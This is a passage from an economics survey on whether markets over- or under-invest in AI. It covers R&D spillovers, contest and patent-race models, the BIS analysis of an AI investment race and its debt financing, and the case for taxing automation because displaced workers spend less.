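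The estimate also covers all productivity growth, including gains from public science and from foreign inventions that no U.S. firm could have charged for. Treating Nordhaus's average as the return on the next dollar would give absurd answers. In the square-root example from the first section, a firm with a capture rate of 2.2 percent would invest $1.2 billion when the planner would invest $2,500 billion.

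### Separating spillovers from rivalry

Bloom and colleagues separated spillovers from business stealing by measuring how close firms are in technology and, separately, in the products they sell. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) repeated the study with data on 1,985 firms through 2015.

Two firms are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in the product market if they sell in the same industries. Both kinds of closeness are measured as a correlation between zero and one. For example, a firm with all its patents in one field has a closeness of 0.71 to a firm that splits its patents evenly between that field and another. For every firm, the researchers added up all other firms' research twice, weighting it once by closeness in technology and once by closeness in products. They estimated how each total affects the firm's market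 value, patents, sales and own research.

If all firms that use similar technology do 10 percent more research, a firm's output rises by about 2.3 percent. If its product-market rivals do 10 percent more, its market value falls by about 0.9 percent. A 10 percent increase in the firm's own stock of research raises its output by only 0.15 percent. The typical firm sells $2.345 a year for each dollar in its stock of past research, so the returns on another dollar of research are

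social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + ½ × 0.086) = 13.6 percent

The factor of one half comes from assuming that half of rivals' loss in market value is from lost sales and the rest from lower prices. About three quarters of the private return is business taken from rivals. Even so, the social return is four times the private return, compared with just under three times in the original study, and it was about the same in 2015 as in 1985.

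Nearly all of the social return comes from the spillover estimate of 0.231, so the result depends on whether other firms' research causes the gain. Similar firms might instead grow at the same time because their field is booming. To test this, both studies used changes in research tax credits, which alter how much firms spend for reasons unrelated to the promise of their technology. With this test, the later study still found an effect of spillovers on productivity, but their estimated effect on market value fell by two thirds. Estimated spillovers were also larger during the dot-com boom, which Lucking and colleagues attribute to investors' enthusiasm for firms that did a lot of research. Data from an AI boom could have the same problem.

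Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, argues that this method overstates the private return. The method counts the full value of sales taken from rivals as a gain to the innovator, but the innovator keeps only what remains after paying to produce the goods. Okumura combines Bloom and colleagues' spillover estimates with a model of U.S. public firms in 2015 and finds that the social return to research is 6.24 times the private return, compared with 2.62 times under the older method.

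Okumura also shows that business stealing can create a gain or loss for society, beyond the transfer between firms. Suppose a worker who earns $100 a day moves from a rival to the innovator. If the rival charges 50 percent more than its costs and the innovator charges only 20 percent more, the value of the worker's daily output falls from $150 to $120, and society loses $30. If the innovator has the higher margin, society gains instead. The innovator has no reason to count either effect. The effect is small on average, but for firms that together make over half of all sales, the gain or loss is worth more than a tenth of the private return.

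Without technology spillovers, the social return in Okumura's main version is only 1.14 times the private return. A dollar of research costs society about $1.20, because the people and equipment it uses would otherwise produce goods that sell for more than they cost to make. For firms that do 80 percent of the research, the social return without spillovers would be below the social cost. The case for underinvestment in this model therefore depends on spillovers. Okumura takes their size from Bloom and colleagues, so the higher ratio with spillovers is not independent evidence that spillovers are large.

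### Growth models with AI

Several recent growth models derive a similar gap for AI by solving both the planner's problem and the market's. In Bao, Yang and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Knowledge Spillovers, and Growth*, the gap comes from how AI uses existing knowledge. Humans can work with a fraction θ of the stock of knowledge A, and only AI can use the rest. New ideas come from two sources, one proportional to

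Φ · θA · L

and the other to

(Φ − 1) · (1 − θ)A

where L is research labor and Φ measures the contribution of AI. Without AI, Φ equals one and the second source disappears. Better AI makes human researchers more productive and also finds ideas in material that people can't process.

Both sources grow with A, so any discovery that adds to A makes later discoveries easier for everyone. AI multiplies this benefit, but the firm that made the discovery still isn't paid for it, so the wedge grows as AI improves. Bao and colleagues find that AI raises growth in both the planner's economy and the market's but can worsen the market's inefficiency and reduce the share of workers in research. They suggest subsidies for research firms, but they don't estimate the size of the effect on inefficiency.

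Chang, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Data Quality*, study data that AI systems generate and other firms use in production. Existing data help to generate more data, so the stock grows faster than the labor used to produce it. In the simple version of their model, the long-run stock is proportional to L^(1/(1−ζ)), where ζ is the strength of this effect. If ζ is 0.5, doubling an AI firm's labor quadruples its data.

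Chang and colleagues' full model adds data from real production, which are more expensive than AI-generated data but reduce errors. Firms use too little of both kinds. When AI-generated data are the main kind, the planner assigns a large share of all workers to generating them, while the market assigns a small share.

The market has too many AI firms as well as too little AI investment. If four firms divide the same workers equally and ζ is 0.5, each ends up with a sixteenth of the data that a single firm would have. The planner always chooses one firm. This result doesn't show that a monopoly would be better in practice, because a real monopolist would charge more than this planner does.

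In other models, the market puts its effort in the wrong places, which a larger research budget alone would not correct. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), firms produce training data as a by-product of their work and ignore how those data will help future automation. If the economy's tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the planner puts more capital than the market does into tasks with little data, because those tasks hold back the rest of the economy. If tasks are good substitutes, the planner puts less capital than the market does into tasks with little data. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), firms combine ideas that are too similar, because they ignore how much a more ambitious combination would add to future knowledge. This holds as long as one discovery raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 172 percent, a condition that is easy to meet. In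 *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era* (Nguyen, 2026), the market undervalues knowledge at the frontier and overvalues work derived from it.

### When AI does the research

AI that does research can strengthen the feedback from one discovery to the next. In Jones and Williams's model, growth settles at a steady rate only if

φ + λσ/(1 − κ) < 1

The first term measures how much past discoveries help produce new ones. The second reflects the extra output from discoveries, which pays for more research. Labor's share of income, 1 − κ, is in the denominator because the supply of workers doesn't grow with output, which slows the process. In the main example, labor's share is 64 percent and the sum is below one. If machines took over enough work to reduce labor's share below about 36 percent, with the other parameters unchanged, the sum would exceed one and growth would keep accelerating.

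Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find a similar condition for an economy with several research sectors that help one another. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate with existing data and found that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

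Near this threshold, early research becomes much more valuable to a planner because it speeds up everything that follows. Whether the wedge also grows depends on who benefits from the feedback. If a developer uses its own model to build a better one and rivals learn nothing from it, the developer keeps the benefit and takes it into account. But if rivals can copy the methods or hire the people who know them, the benefit spills over to them, and stronger feedback makes the spillover larger. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, also raise the possibility that AI reduces spillovers by filtering out information that later turns out to be useful.

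### Ordinary research and a race for one prize

Critics can object that these estimates describe ordinary corporate research, where thousands of firms work on different products. A few AI developers racing to build the same technology may duplicate far more of each other's work. Jones and Williams include patent races in their model, but only through λ, and their lower bound of 0.5 comes from averages across industries.

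If Jones and Williams's main example used GATE's default λ of 0.14, the planner would do only 60 percent as much research as the market. But that value is low largely because extra money brings in relatively little extra research labor. Part of the money raises the pay of scarce researchers, which is a cost to the developer but a transfer from society's point of view. With the 0.4 that GATE uses for labor alone, the planner would do 1.4 times as much research as the market. Society can still lose the work that researchers hired away from other firms would have done there.

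Ordinary data also show signs of racing. Lucking and colleagues found that when a firm's rivals did 10 percent more research, the firm raised its own research relative to sales by 5.4 percent and produced fewer patents. This response to rivals grew stronger over time. Even so, the social return to research was on average far above the private return.

The estimates also cover only research. Hardware makes up about two thirds of AI investment in GATE's starting values and creates fewer spillovers because chips are rival.

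A bigger difference between AI and ordinary research may be how much the winner could earn. In Jones and Williams's main example, the owners of all designs together earn profits of about 8 percent of output. As products replace one another faster, the market's research spending rises toward that total but can't exceed it, because firms would lose money. With λ at 0.5, the planner spends 11 percent of output, so business stealing alone can't cause overinvestment unless profits are larger. AI developers are competing for a share of the value of most human work, and workers worldwide earn nearly half of world output. Investors who expect the winner to keep even a quarter of those earnings could rationally spend more than 8 percent of output, even if several developers were doing much the same research.

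## The view that competition for the lead makes firms invest too much

If a few developers will earn most of the profit from AI, every developer has a reason to spend heavily to become one of them, even when the extra spending adds little to the technology. Economists model this as a contest. Golub's suggestion that a winner-take-all market could act like a subsidy to research rests on the same idea.

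### Spending to win a fixed prize

In the simplest contest, N firms compete for a prize V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends x and all firms together spend X, it expects a profit of

V · x/X − x

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so the firm keeps spending until V(X − x)/X² = 1. If all the firms are alike, X = Nx, which gives

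spending per firm = (N − 1)V/N²

total spending = (N − 1)V/N

With three firms and a prize of $300 billion, each firm spends $66.7 billion and together they spend $200 billion. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth $100 billion, so it expects a profit of $33.3 billion. If all three halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and their profits would double. But any one of them could then gain by spending more. With ten firms, total spending rises to $270 billion.

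The result depends on how strongly spending affects the outcome. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2024) uses a general version of the contest in which extra spending can have diminishing effects. For example, if a firm's chance of winning depends on the square root of its spending, the three firms spend only $100 billion.

*Rent seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) credits the economist Gordon Tullock with the idea that such contests are wasteful. He observed in 1967 that society loses when people compete for a privileged benefit. Suppose three firms lobby for the only license to import a product. The license is worth the same whoever gets it, so all the money they spend on lobbying is wasted. The $200 billion is a complete waste only if, as in this example, the prize is a transfer from someone else and the spending does nothing to enlarge it. AI investment doesn't fully meet either condition,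 since it also produces data centers and models that people use.

The square-root example from the first section shows how much this matters. Suppose total investment of X billion dollars creates a benefit of 100√X billion. The firms keep a share a of that benefit and divide it in proportion to their spending. Total investment is then

X = [100a · (1 − 1/(2N))]²

If three firms keep half of the benefit, they invest $1,736 billion. That is 2.8 times the $625 billion that would maximize their joint profit, but 69 percent of the $2,500 billion the planner would invest. Three firms would invest more than the planner only if they kept more than 60 percent of the benefit.

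### Patent races

In a patent race, the first firm to make a discovery wins the prize. Extra spending has some value to society because it brings the discovery sooner.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays its whole research budget at the start. The budget x gives it a chance h of making the discovery in any given year. If its rivals' yearly chances add up to a and the interest rate is r, the firm expects a profit of

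V · h/(r + a + h) − x

A small increase in h is worth V(r + a)/(r + a + h)² to the firm. If the discovery is also worth V to society, the same increase is worth Vr/(r + a + h)² to society, because society gains from an earlier discovery and gains the same amount whichever firm makes it. The firm's gain is therefore (r + a)/r times society's. If the number of firms is fixed and greater than one, each firm spends more than the planner would have it spend.

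Suppose three AI labs race for a discovery worth $300 billion, the interest rate is 10 percent, and a lab that spends x billion dollars has a 0.02√x chance of making the discovery each year. A lab that spends $25 billion, for example, has a 10 percent chance each year. The planner would have each lab spend $11.1 billion, and the discovery would take five years on average. In the race, each lab spends $28.4 billion, and the discovery takes 3.1 years on average. The earlier discovery is worth $29 billion more, but the three labs together spend $52 billion more.

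This assumes that the winner collects the discovery's full value to society. If the winner still gets $300 billion but the discovery is worth more than about $940 billion to society, the labs spend too little.

A race can also attract too many firms. Loury assumed that research has increasing returns at first, so very small labs are inefficient. At the planner's level of research in the example, a new lab would expect to gain about three times what it would add for society, because most of its expected winnings would otherwise have gone to other labs. When nothing limits entry, labs therefore keep entering until there are too many, each smaller than the most efficient size.

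Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated Loury's model, assuming instead that firms pay for research each year until someone wins. In Loury's version, a new rival makes each firm spend less, because it reduces the chance that a budget paid upfront will bring in the prize. In Lee and Wilde's, a new rival also shortens the race, so each firm expects to pay for less time and spends more each year. As in Loury's model, each firm spends more than a planner would choose for a given number of firms, and too many firms enter if entry has a fixed cost. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they commit to data centers years ahead but pay salaries and rent computing power as they go.

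Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity*, consider a market with several winners. Each firm pays for research that lowers its own production cost, and firms enter until none makes a profit. The firms repeat one another's work, whereas the planner would pay for one research program and let everyone use the results.

In their model, an industry can spend too much on research and still make less progress than it should. Suppose 1 percent more research lowers production cost by 0.25 percent. If a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 1 percent, five firms enter, and each spends 16 percent as much as the planner would on a single program, for a total of 80 percent. If the price cut raises sales by only 0.5 percent, ten firms enter, and each spends about 12 percent as much as the planner, for a total 17 percent above the planner's spending. But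 production costs are then 71 percent higher than under the planner, because no firm can use the others' results.

### Replacing the previous winner

*A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt 1992) describes growth as a series of patent races, with a new race starting each time someone wins. Skilled workers either make goods or do research. Each discovery multiplies productivity by γ, and its owner has a monopoly until someone makes the next discovery.

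If n of the L skilled workers do research, they make λn discoveries a year on average. The monopolist charges 1/α times its cost. Research in the market settles at the level where

λγ · [(1 − α)/α] · (L − n) / (r + λn) = 1

and the planner's choice satisfies

λ(γ − 1) · (1/α) · (L − n) / [r − λn(γ − 1)] = 1

Each left-hand side compares the value of one more worker in research with the worker's value in making goods, measured in wages for the market and in output for the planner.

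Business stealing explains why the market has γ where the planner has γ − 1. A discovery that raises productivity by 10 percent gives society only that 10 percent gain, but its owner takes over the whole market, including the profits the previous monopolist was earning.

The other differences discourage research. The factor 1 − α appears only in the market's formula because the monopolist doesn't collect all the value users get. The denominators differ because the monopolist's profits end with the next discovery, which adds λn to its discount rate. Society keeps the improvement and builds on it, so the planner uses a lower rate.

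Aghion and Howitt concluded that the market could therefore do too much or too little research. The table gives the share of skilled workers in research when the interest rate is 5 percent, the monopolist charges twice its cost, and λL is 0.4. At that value of λL, putting every skilled worker into research would produce a discovery every two and a half years.

| Productivity gain per discovery | Market | Planner |
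|---|---|---|
| 7% | 46% | 21% |
| 10% | 46% | 75% |

The market's share barely changes with the size of the improvement, because taking over the market is worth nearly as much after a small improvement as after a larger one. The planner's share changes a lot, and the two shares are equal at a gain of about 8 percent. In this model, firms do too much research when small improvements can win them large profits.

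*The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (Stanford Economic Review, 2026) applies this argument to AI. It describes "arms races" in which firms invest mainly to stay ahead of rivals. It suggests that cheaper competitors, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, could either make leading less attractive by shortening the time a leader can earn high profits, or push firms to race even harder.

Only the first effect appears in Aghion and Howitt's formula, where faster replacement raises λn and lowers the value of a discovery. In their model, the current monopolist does no research because its next discovery would mostly replace its own profits. Leading AI developers do a lot of research, so the model leaves out much of the competition that people mean by an AI race.

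### A contest for a few dominant positions

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) uses the argument to make an estimate for AI. Rungcharoenkitkul is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions that bring most of the revenue, and they invest more than the technology's returns to society justify.

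The number of dominant positions affects how much firms spend. *The AI investment race* cites a 1996 paper by Clark and Riis on contests with several winners. In such a contest, a draw weighted by spending picks the first winner, and another draw picks the next from the remaining firms. If two prizes of $150 billion replace the single $300 billion prize, three firms spend $125 billion in total rather than $200 billion. Each firm has less reason to outspend the others because it can lose the first draw and still win the second.

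A firm also gains by committing before its rivals do. If one of the three firms competing for the single $300 billion prize makes a commitment that its rivals can see and that it can't undo, it does best by spending $112.5 billion, up from $66.7 billion. Its two rivals then have worse odds, so they cut their spending to $56.3 billion each. The early firm's chance of winning rises from one in three to one in two, and its expected profit rises from $33.3 billion to $37.5 billion. Total spending rises from $200 billion to $225 billion, while the three firms' combined profit falls from $100 billion to $75 billion. Every firm would like to go first, so they all have a reason to build before they know how large the market will be. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that this rush makes a bust more likely.

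Debt lets firms invest money they have not yet earned. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reports that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet deals finance a rising share of AI infrastructure. Borrowing can make a bad investment attractive to shareholders if lenders underestimate the risk. Suppose a $100 billion project has an even chance of returning $180 billion or nothing, so it loses $10 billion on average. If shareholders put in $20 billion and borrow the rest without interest, they gain $30 billion on average and the lenders lose $40 billion. Lenders who understood the risk would ask for $160 billion back if the project succeeded, in order to break even on average. Shareholders would then expect to lose $10 billion and would reject the project.

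Debt also makes a bust worse. AI hardware is specialized, so a firm that has to sell its chips quickly will find few buyers except other AI firms, which may be short of money at the same time. The sale lowers the value of other firms' chips and can force further sales. In *The AI investment race*, the losses from such fire sales grow with debt.

AI firms also finance each other. In circular financing, a chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, which then commits to buying its chips or computing power. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) studied deals from 2021 to 2025. They found that 55.2 percent of the money invested in AI firms came from other AI firms, and 46.4 percent of that money was in deals where one side also supplied the other. They point out that these deals have ordinary business reasons, such as securing scarce inputs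 and dealing with a lack of information about a partner. But in Rungcharoenkitkul's network analysis, the failure of one firm can bring down others, especially when a few firms are at the center of the network.

Competitors' stakes in one another could restrain the race as well as finance it. A cloud company that develops its own models and owns part of a rival developer loses some money when it takes that rival's customers. In the three-firm contest, if each firm counted a fifth of its rivals' profits as its own, total spending would fall from $200 billion to $160 billion. Stakes that chipmakers hold in their customers don't have this effect, because a chipmaker gains when developers spend more.

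Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters using company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, which *The AI investment race* calls conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. This rises to about three times when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices raise sales by less.

Matching the model to accounts and deals doesn't test whether competition for the lead drives the spending. Firms might invest just as much because they expect AI to be extremely productive. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the surge in spending by the largest U.S. technology firms to infer how large a productivity boom those firms expect. Both explanations could be partly right, since a more productive technology would also make the lead more valuable.

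### What the efficient level leaves out

The estimate of 1.5 depends on what counts as efficient. The summary of *The AI investment race* refers to a "socially efficient level" but doesn't list the benefits and costs behind it. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) includes a closely related calculation, based on a contest model by Rungcharoenkitkul, that defines the AI sector's "net economic surplus" as revenue minus capital spending and debt service. This surplus falls as competition pushes investment up, and it can turn negative if AI is half as productive as expected and investors withdraw part of the financing.

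That measure includes what AI firms earn, but not any value users get above the price they pay or knowledge spillovers to firms outside the sector. It is therefore close to the cartel comparison from the first section. If the efficient level in *The AI investment race* is based on the same measure, AI firms could invest more than that level and still invest less than a planner who counts the value to users would choose.

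Suppose three firms build computing capacity and sell all of it at one price. A firm that adds capacity pushes the price down, and its rivals bear most of the lost revenue. The less elastic demand is, the further the price falls and the more the firms regret their combined investment. But users gain what the firms lose on existing sales, because they pay the lower price.

The table shows this for a version with constant elasticity, which is much simpler than Rungcharoenkitkul's model. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 2 percent.

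| Elasticity of demand | Investment compared with the firms' joint best | Investment compared with a planner who counts users |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 times | 0.71 times |
| 2 | 2.8 times | 0.69 times |
| 1.5 | 3.6 times | 0.69 times |

Firms' over-investment, measured against the level that would maximize their joint profit, grows as demand becomes less elastic, as it does in the BIS estimates. A planner who counts benefits to users would want more investment in every row of the table.

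The benefits that firms don't capture need not be very large to reverse the BIS result. Suppose revenue grows with the square root of investment, and users and firms outside the sector gain a fixed amount for each dollar of revenue. If firms invest 1.5 times the amount that maximizes their joint profit, they still invest too little for society once that outside gain exceeds 22 cents per dollar of revenue. If they invest three times the joint-profit amount, the threshold is 73 cents. These thresholds don't apply if Rungcharoenkitkul's benchmark already includes users' gains, because spillovers alone would then have to be large enough to reverse the result.

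### When a race can still waste money

The reply is strongest for computing capacity. Suppose every unit of capacity costs the same to build and sells at the same price, and the firms together at least break even. The price then covers the cost of the last unit, so some user values that unit at least as much as it cost. Unless the investment harms others or displaces something more valuable, society hasn't built too much capacity. Competition for market share can therefore reduce profits greatly without wasting capacity.

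Research and training are different because several firms can pay for the same work. Suppose three developers each spend $30 billion training models that do the same work. A planner would train one model, copy it and save $60 billion. Each developer may still make a profit, so the break-even test doesn't detect the waste. The saving is smaller if the models differ in ways that users value, but this duplication is the main reason to expect that a race wastes money even after counting users' gains. It occurs in the same research spending that creates the largest spillovers, so the two effects have to be compared within research.

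Investors can also be wrong about demand. In the BIS account, disappointing revenue turns the boom into a bust, and larger booms lead to deeper busts. BIS compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s. Each began with a real technological advance that attracted more money than commercial returns could justify, and each ended in a recession. In a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* (2026), Rungcharoenkitkul calls potential demand for AI "clearly vast" but notes that after only three years, investment is on track to outgrow all of these earlier booms relative to its starting level.

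Investors' losses in a bust don't show that society would have been better off without the investment. Johnson and Novelli (2025), in *AI speculative boom*, distinguish booms that leave something useful behind, such as the mid-nineteenth-century railway boom, from those that don't. Passengers could use a railway line for decades after its first shareholders had lost their money. AI hardware has less time to prove useful. GATE assumes that about 30 percent of it wears out each year, so if demand arrives five years late, only about a sixth of the original capacity is left to meet it. Trained models and research methods can last longer, though newer ones may soon replace them.

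A bust also harms people who never invested in AI. Workers lose their jobs in a recession, and firms in other industries may find it harder to borrow. An AI firm has little reason to consider these harms when it takes on more debt, which gives a planner a separate reason to want less investment, or at least less borrowing. The race could also affect what developers build. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri model the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as a winner-takes-all contest and warn that it may produce a less safe system, a harm that revenue and capital spending don't measure.

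## The view that firms automate too much because displaced workers spend less

The firms that buy AI from developers may also compete in a way that leaves them all worse off. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a firm that replaces a worker with AI saves the whole wage but bears only part of the sales lost when that worker spends less. This demand externality comes from adopting automation, whereas research spillovers and contests for the lead come from developing it.

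### How the gap arises

The model has N identical firms in one sector. A worker does a task for a wage w and AI does it for a lower cost c, so automating a task saves

s = w − c

Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's goods. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost pay through new jobs or transfers. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

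Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI into the next one costs an extra kα.

All firms make the same amount of the same product, so they share the sector's revenue equally, and a firm that automates one more task bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. It stops when s − ℓ/N − kα = 0. Firms that chose a common rate to maximize their joint profit would count the whole loss and stop when s − ℓ − kα = 0. This gives

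rate each firm chooses alone = (s − ℓ/N)/k

rate that maximizes joint profit = (s − ℓ)/k

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

as long as both rates are between zero and 100 percent. A monopolist has no gap, because it bears the whole loss itself. As the number of firms grows, the gap rises toward ℓ/k.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, and k is $100. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30 percent of lost pay. Automating a task then saves $70 and reduces the sector's sales by $35. The table shows how much firms automate and their profit gain over no automation, averaged over all their tasks.

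| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| 7 | 65% | $1.63 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

With seven firms, workers lose 45.5 percent of their income, compared with 24.5 percent at the joint-profit rate. Foreseeing this doesn't change what a firm does, because its best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. If one firm stayed at 35 percent while the other six automated 65 percent, it would lose $2.88 per task instead of gaining $1.63.

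Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also let wages adjust. Their example has seven firms and otherwise uses the same numbers, but the wage falls steadily as automation spreads and would reach half its original level at full automation. Firms then automate 44 percent of tasks in equilibrium, while cooperating firms would automate 26 percent. A planner who gives workers' income a weight of 0.3 and profit 0.7 would automate 4 percent. Lower wages reduce both the saving from automation and the spending that each layoff removes, so the gap between firms acting alone and together shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. The gap would disappear if wages fell to the cost of AI.

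### Lower prices and idle workers

In the basic model, each firm makes the same amount however much it automates, so when demand falls, the price drops until everything sells. The revenue firms lose is therefore money buyers save, and neither the joint-profit benchmark nor the planner's measure includes that saving. When discussing more productive AI, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that counting income in dollars understates what people gain from lower prices.

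Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* responds to a popular scenario in which layoffs and falling spending feed each other with "no natural brake". Albrecht argues that prices are the brake, because people buy more when prices fall. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, falling prices do keep goods selling, but they don't restore profits or wages.

A planner who also counted buyers' savings would consider what displaced workers do next. If all the pay they recover comes from new jobs and time out of work has no value, a displaced worker in the fixed-wage example produces $30 elsewhere. That only matches the cost of the AI, so this planner would automate nothing. If workers recovered 80 percent of their pay, the planner would automate 50 percent of tasks and seven firms would automate 69 percent. Firms would still automate too much, but now because they save a full wage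 when the worker's time is worth less elsewhere, which can happen without any loss of demand.

The size of the demand effect also depends on how broadly the model defines a sector. Workers might spend half their income on mass-market goods, but they spend very little on the products of any one industry. If λ were 2 percent, each automated task would reduce the sector's sales by only $1.40, and the gap could be at most 1.4 percentage points. The remaining losses would fall on other industries. The argument therefore holds only if firms across much of the economy automate together, and an agreement within one industry would help little.

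### Why a tax works and basic income doesn't

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task, equal to the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals, can close the gap. With seven firms and fixed wages, the tax is $30 per task. Automating a task then saves a firm $40 after tax and costs it $5 of its own sales, so the firm stops automating at 35 percent of tasks, the rate that maximizes the firms' joint profit.

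A universal basic income paid from general revenue raises each firm's sales by an amount that doesn't depend on how much the firm automates, so it reduces the losses without changing how much firms choose to automate. A tax on profits doesn't change that choice either. If a firm keeps 70 cents of each dollar of profit, the level of automation that maximizes its profit before tax also maximizes its profit after tax.

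Wage insurance and retraining also narrow the gap, by raising η, the share of lost pay that workers recover. Giving workers a share of profits narrows it by returning some money to the sector. But even if workers received all profits, seven firms would still automate 61 percent of tasks. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, η would be above one and firms would automate too little, so the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

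The case for the tax also ends when AI becomes cheap and easy enough to use that s is at least k + ℓ, because full automation then maximizes joint profit too. In the example, this happens if k falls from $100 to $35. In that case, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a profit tax, since the remaining problem is who receives the income. Transformative AI would probably bring many industries close to this point, so the tax is mainly a policy for the transition.

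### Whether other spending replaces the lost demand

Owners receive some of the income that workers lose. If owners spent half of their profits in the sector, seven firms would automate 61 percent of tasks instead of 65 percent. What owners spend outside the sector still supports sales there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich owners buy few extra mass-market goods, and that the firms making those goods can't quickly switch to luxury products. This explains why particular firms would lose sales, but not, by itself, why total spending would fall.

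Owners also save, and their savings can finance investment. If people want to save more, interest rates normally fall until others borrow and spend the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in an economy without frictions, this adjustment would remove the case for a corrective tax. They argue that the loss is real if interest rates are already near zero and can't fall enough, or if displaced workers can't borrow against future earnings. Their model has a single period and no interest rate, so they can't use it to test this argument.

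Fornaro and Wolf (2026) study the same externality in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, using a model with saving, investment and a central bank. In their numerical example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent. If the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) fixed, output eventually falls 7 percent, because income shifts to owners, who spend less of it than workers do. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment instead, output eventually rises 10 percent. Investment drives the boom at first, and workers later consume more than they did before AI.

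The central bank faces two obstacles. Automation reduces the demand for labor, so full employment requires lower real wages. Because employers rarely cut wages in dollar terms, inflation has to lower real wages early on. Later, weak spending by workers may require an interest rate below zero. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies, which reduce firms' labor costs and support workers' incomes.

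*Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) also finds that AI adoption causes unemployment unless monetary policy responds, and adds that a central bank can't direct its support to particular sectors. MacDonell, an economist quoted by Finviz, says the U.S. central bank has room to respond because the country is far from the point where interest rates can't fall enough.

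New firms can help by hiring displaced workers, which raises η, but new competitors in the same market make the problem worse because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A basic income can also worsen the problem by raising sales, which attracts more competitors.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar 2026) models an economy in which prices adjust freely and households save. Automation lowers consumption and the capital stock in one scenario and raises both in another, and Bayraktar places the current U.S. economy near the boundary between them. The first scenario assumes that automation makes existing capital obsolete much faster. At the level of automation firms choose, about 18 percent of capital depreciates each year, compared with 6 percent without automation. An earlier version was titled *The Demand Externality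 of Automation*, but in the later version Bayraktar states that the comparison between firms' choices and a policymaker's has no bearing on efficiency.

Evidence from layoffs is limited. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the clearest sign of their mechanism would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and that layoffs have not yet reached the necessary scale. They present the externality as a vulnerability and don't claim that it is already causing a crisis.

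### A market with two possible outcomes

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) is a direct reply to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. It models a regional economy in which every service firm already uses AI and chooses whether to also keep a full team of specialists. A firm with a team earns a higher margin on each sale, but the team's payroll is a fixed cost, so keeping the team is worthwhile only if the firm sells enough.

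Suppose a full team costs $100,000 a year and AI could replace 55 percent of that payroll. After paying for AI but before payroll, a firm keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales with a full team and 60 cents without one. If all firms keep their teams, each sells $200,000 of services. The full team's extra margin is then worth $60,000, more than the $55,000 that automating would save. Now suppose all firms automate, and the workers would have spent half their lost pay locally. Each firm's sales fall to $172,500 and the extra margin is worth only $51,750, so no firm wants to rebuild its team alone. Each firm earns $58,500, compared with $80,000 when all keep their teams.

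Firms' expectations can therefore decide the outcome, and a temporary payment from automated firms to those with full teams can restore the better one. A permanent tax is unnecessary because firms keep their teams voluntarily once enough others do. With these numbers, however, both outcomes are possible only if AI can replace between 52 and 60 percent of payroll. Above that range every firm automates, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

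Banerjee and Wang also find that local ownership of firms can make the bad outcome possible under more conditions, because payments for AI leave the region no matter who owns the firms. Their welfare measure leaves out the AI supplier, which suits a region or country that buys its AI from elsewhere. For the world as a whole, however, payments for AI are income that the supplier can spend on staff and data centers.

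### What excess adoption means for AI developers

When firms automate too much, AI developers earn more revenue from the same technology. In the example with seven firms and fixed wages, firms automate 65 percent of tasks rather than 35 percent, so they spend 86 percent more on AI. If developers' profits rise in proportion, and profits grow with the square root of investment as in the first section's example, developers invest about 3.4 times as much.

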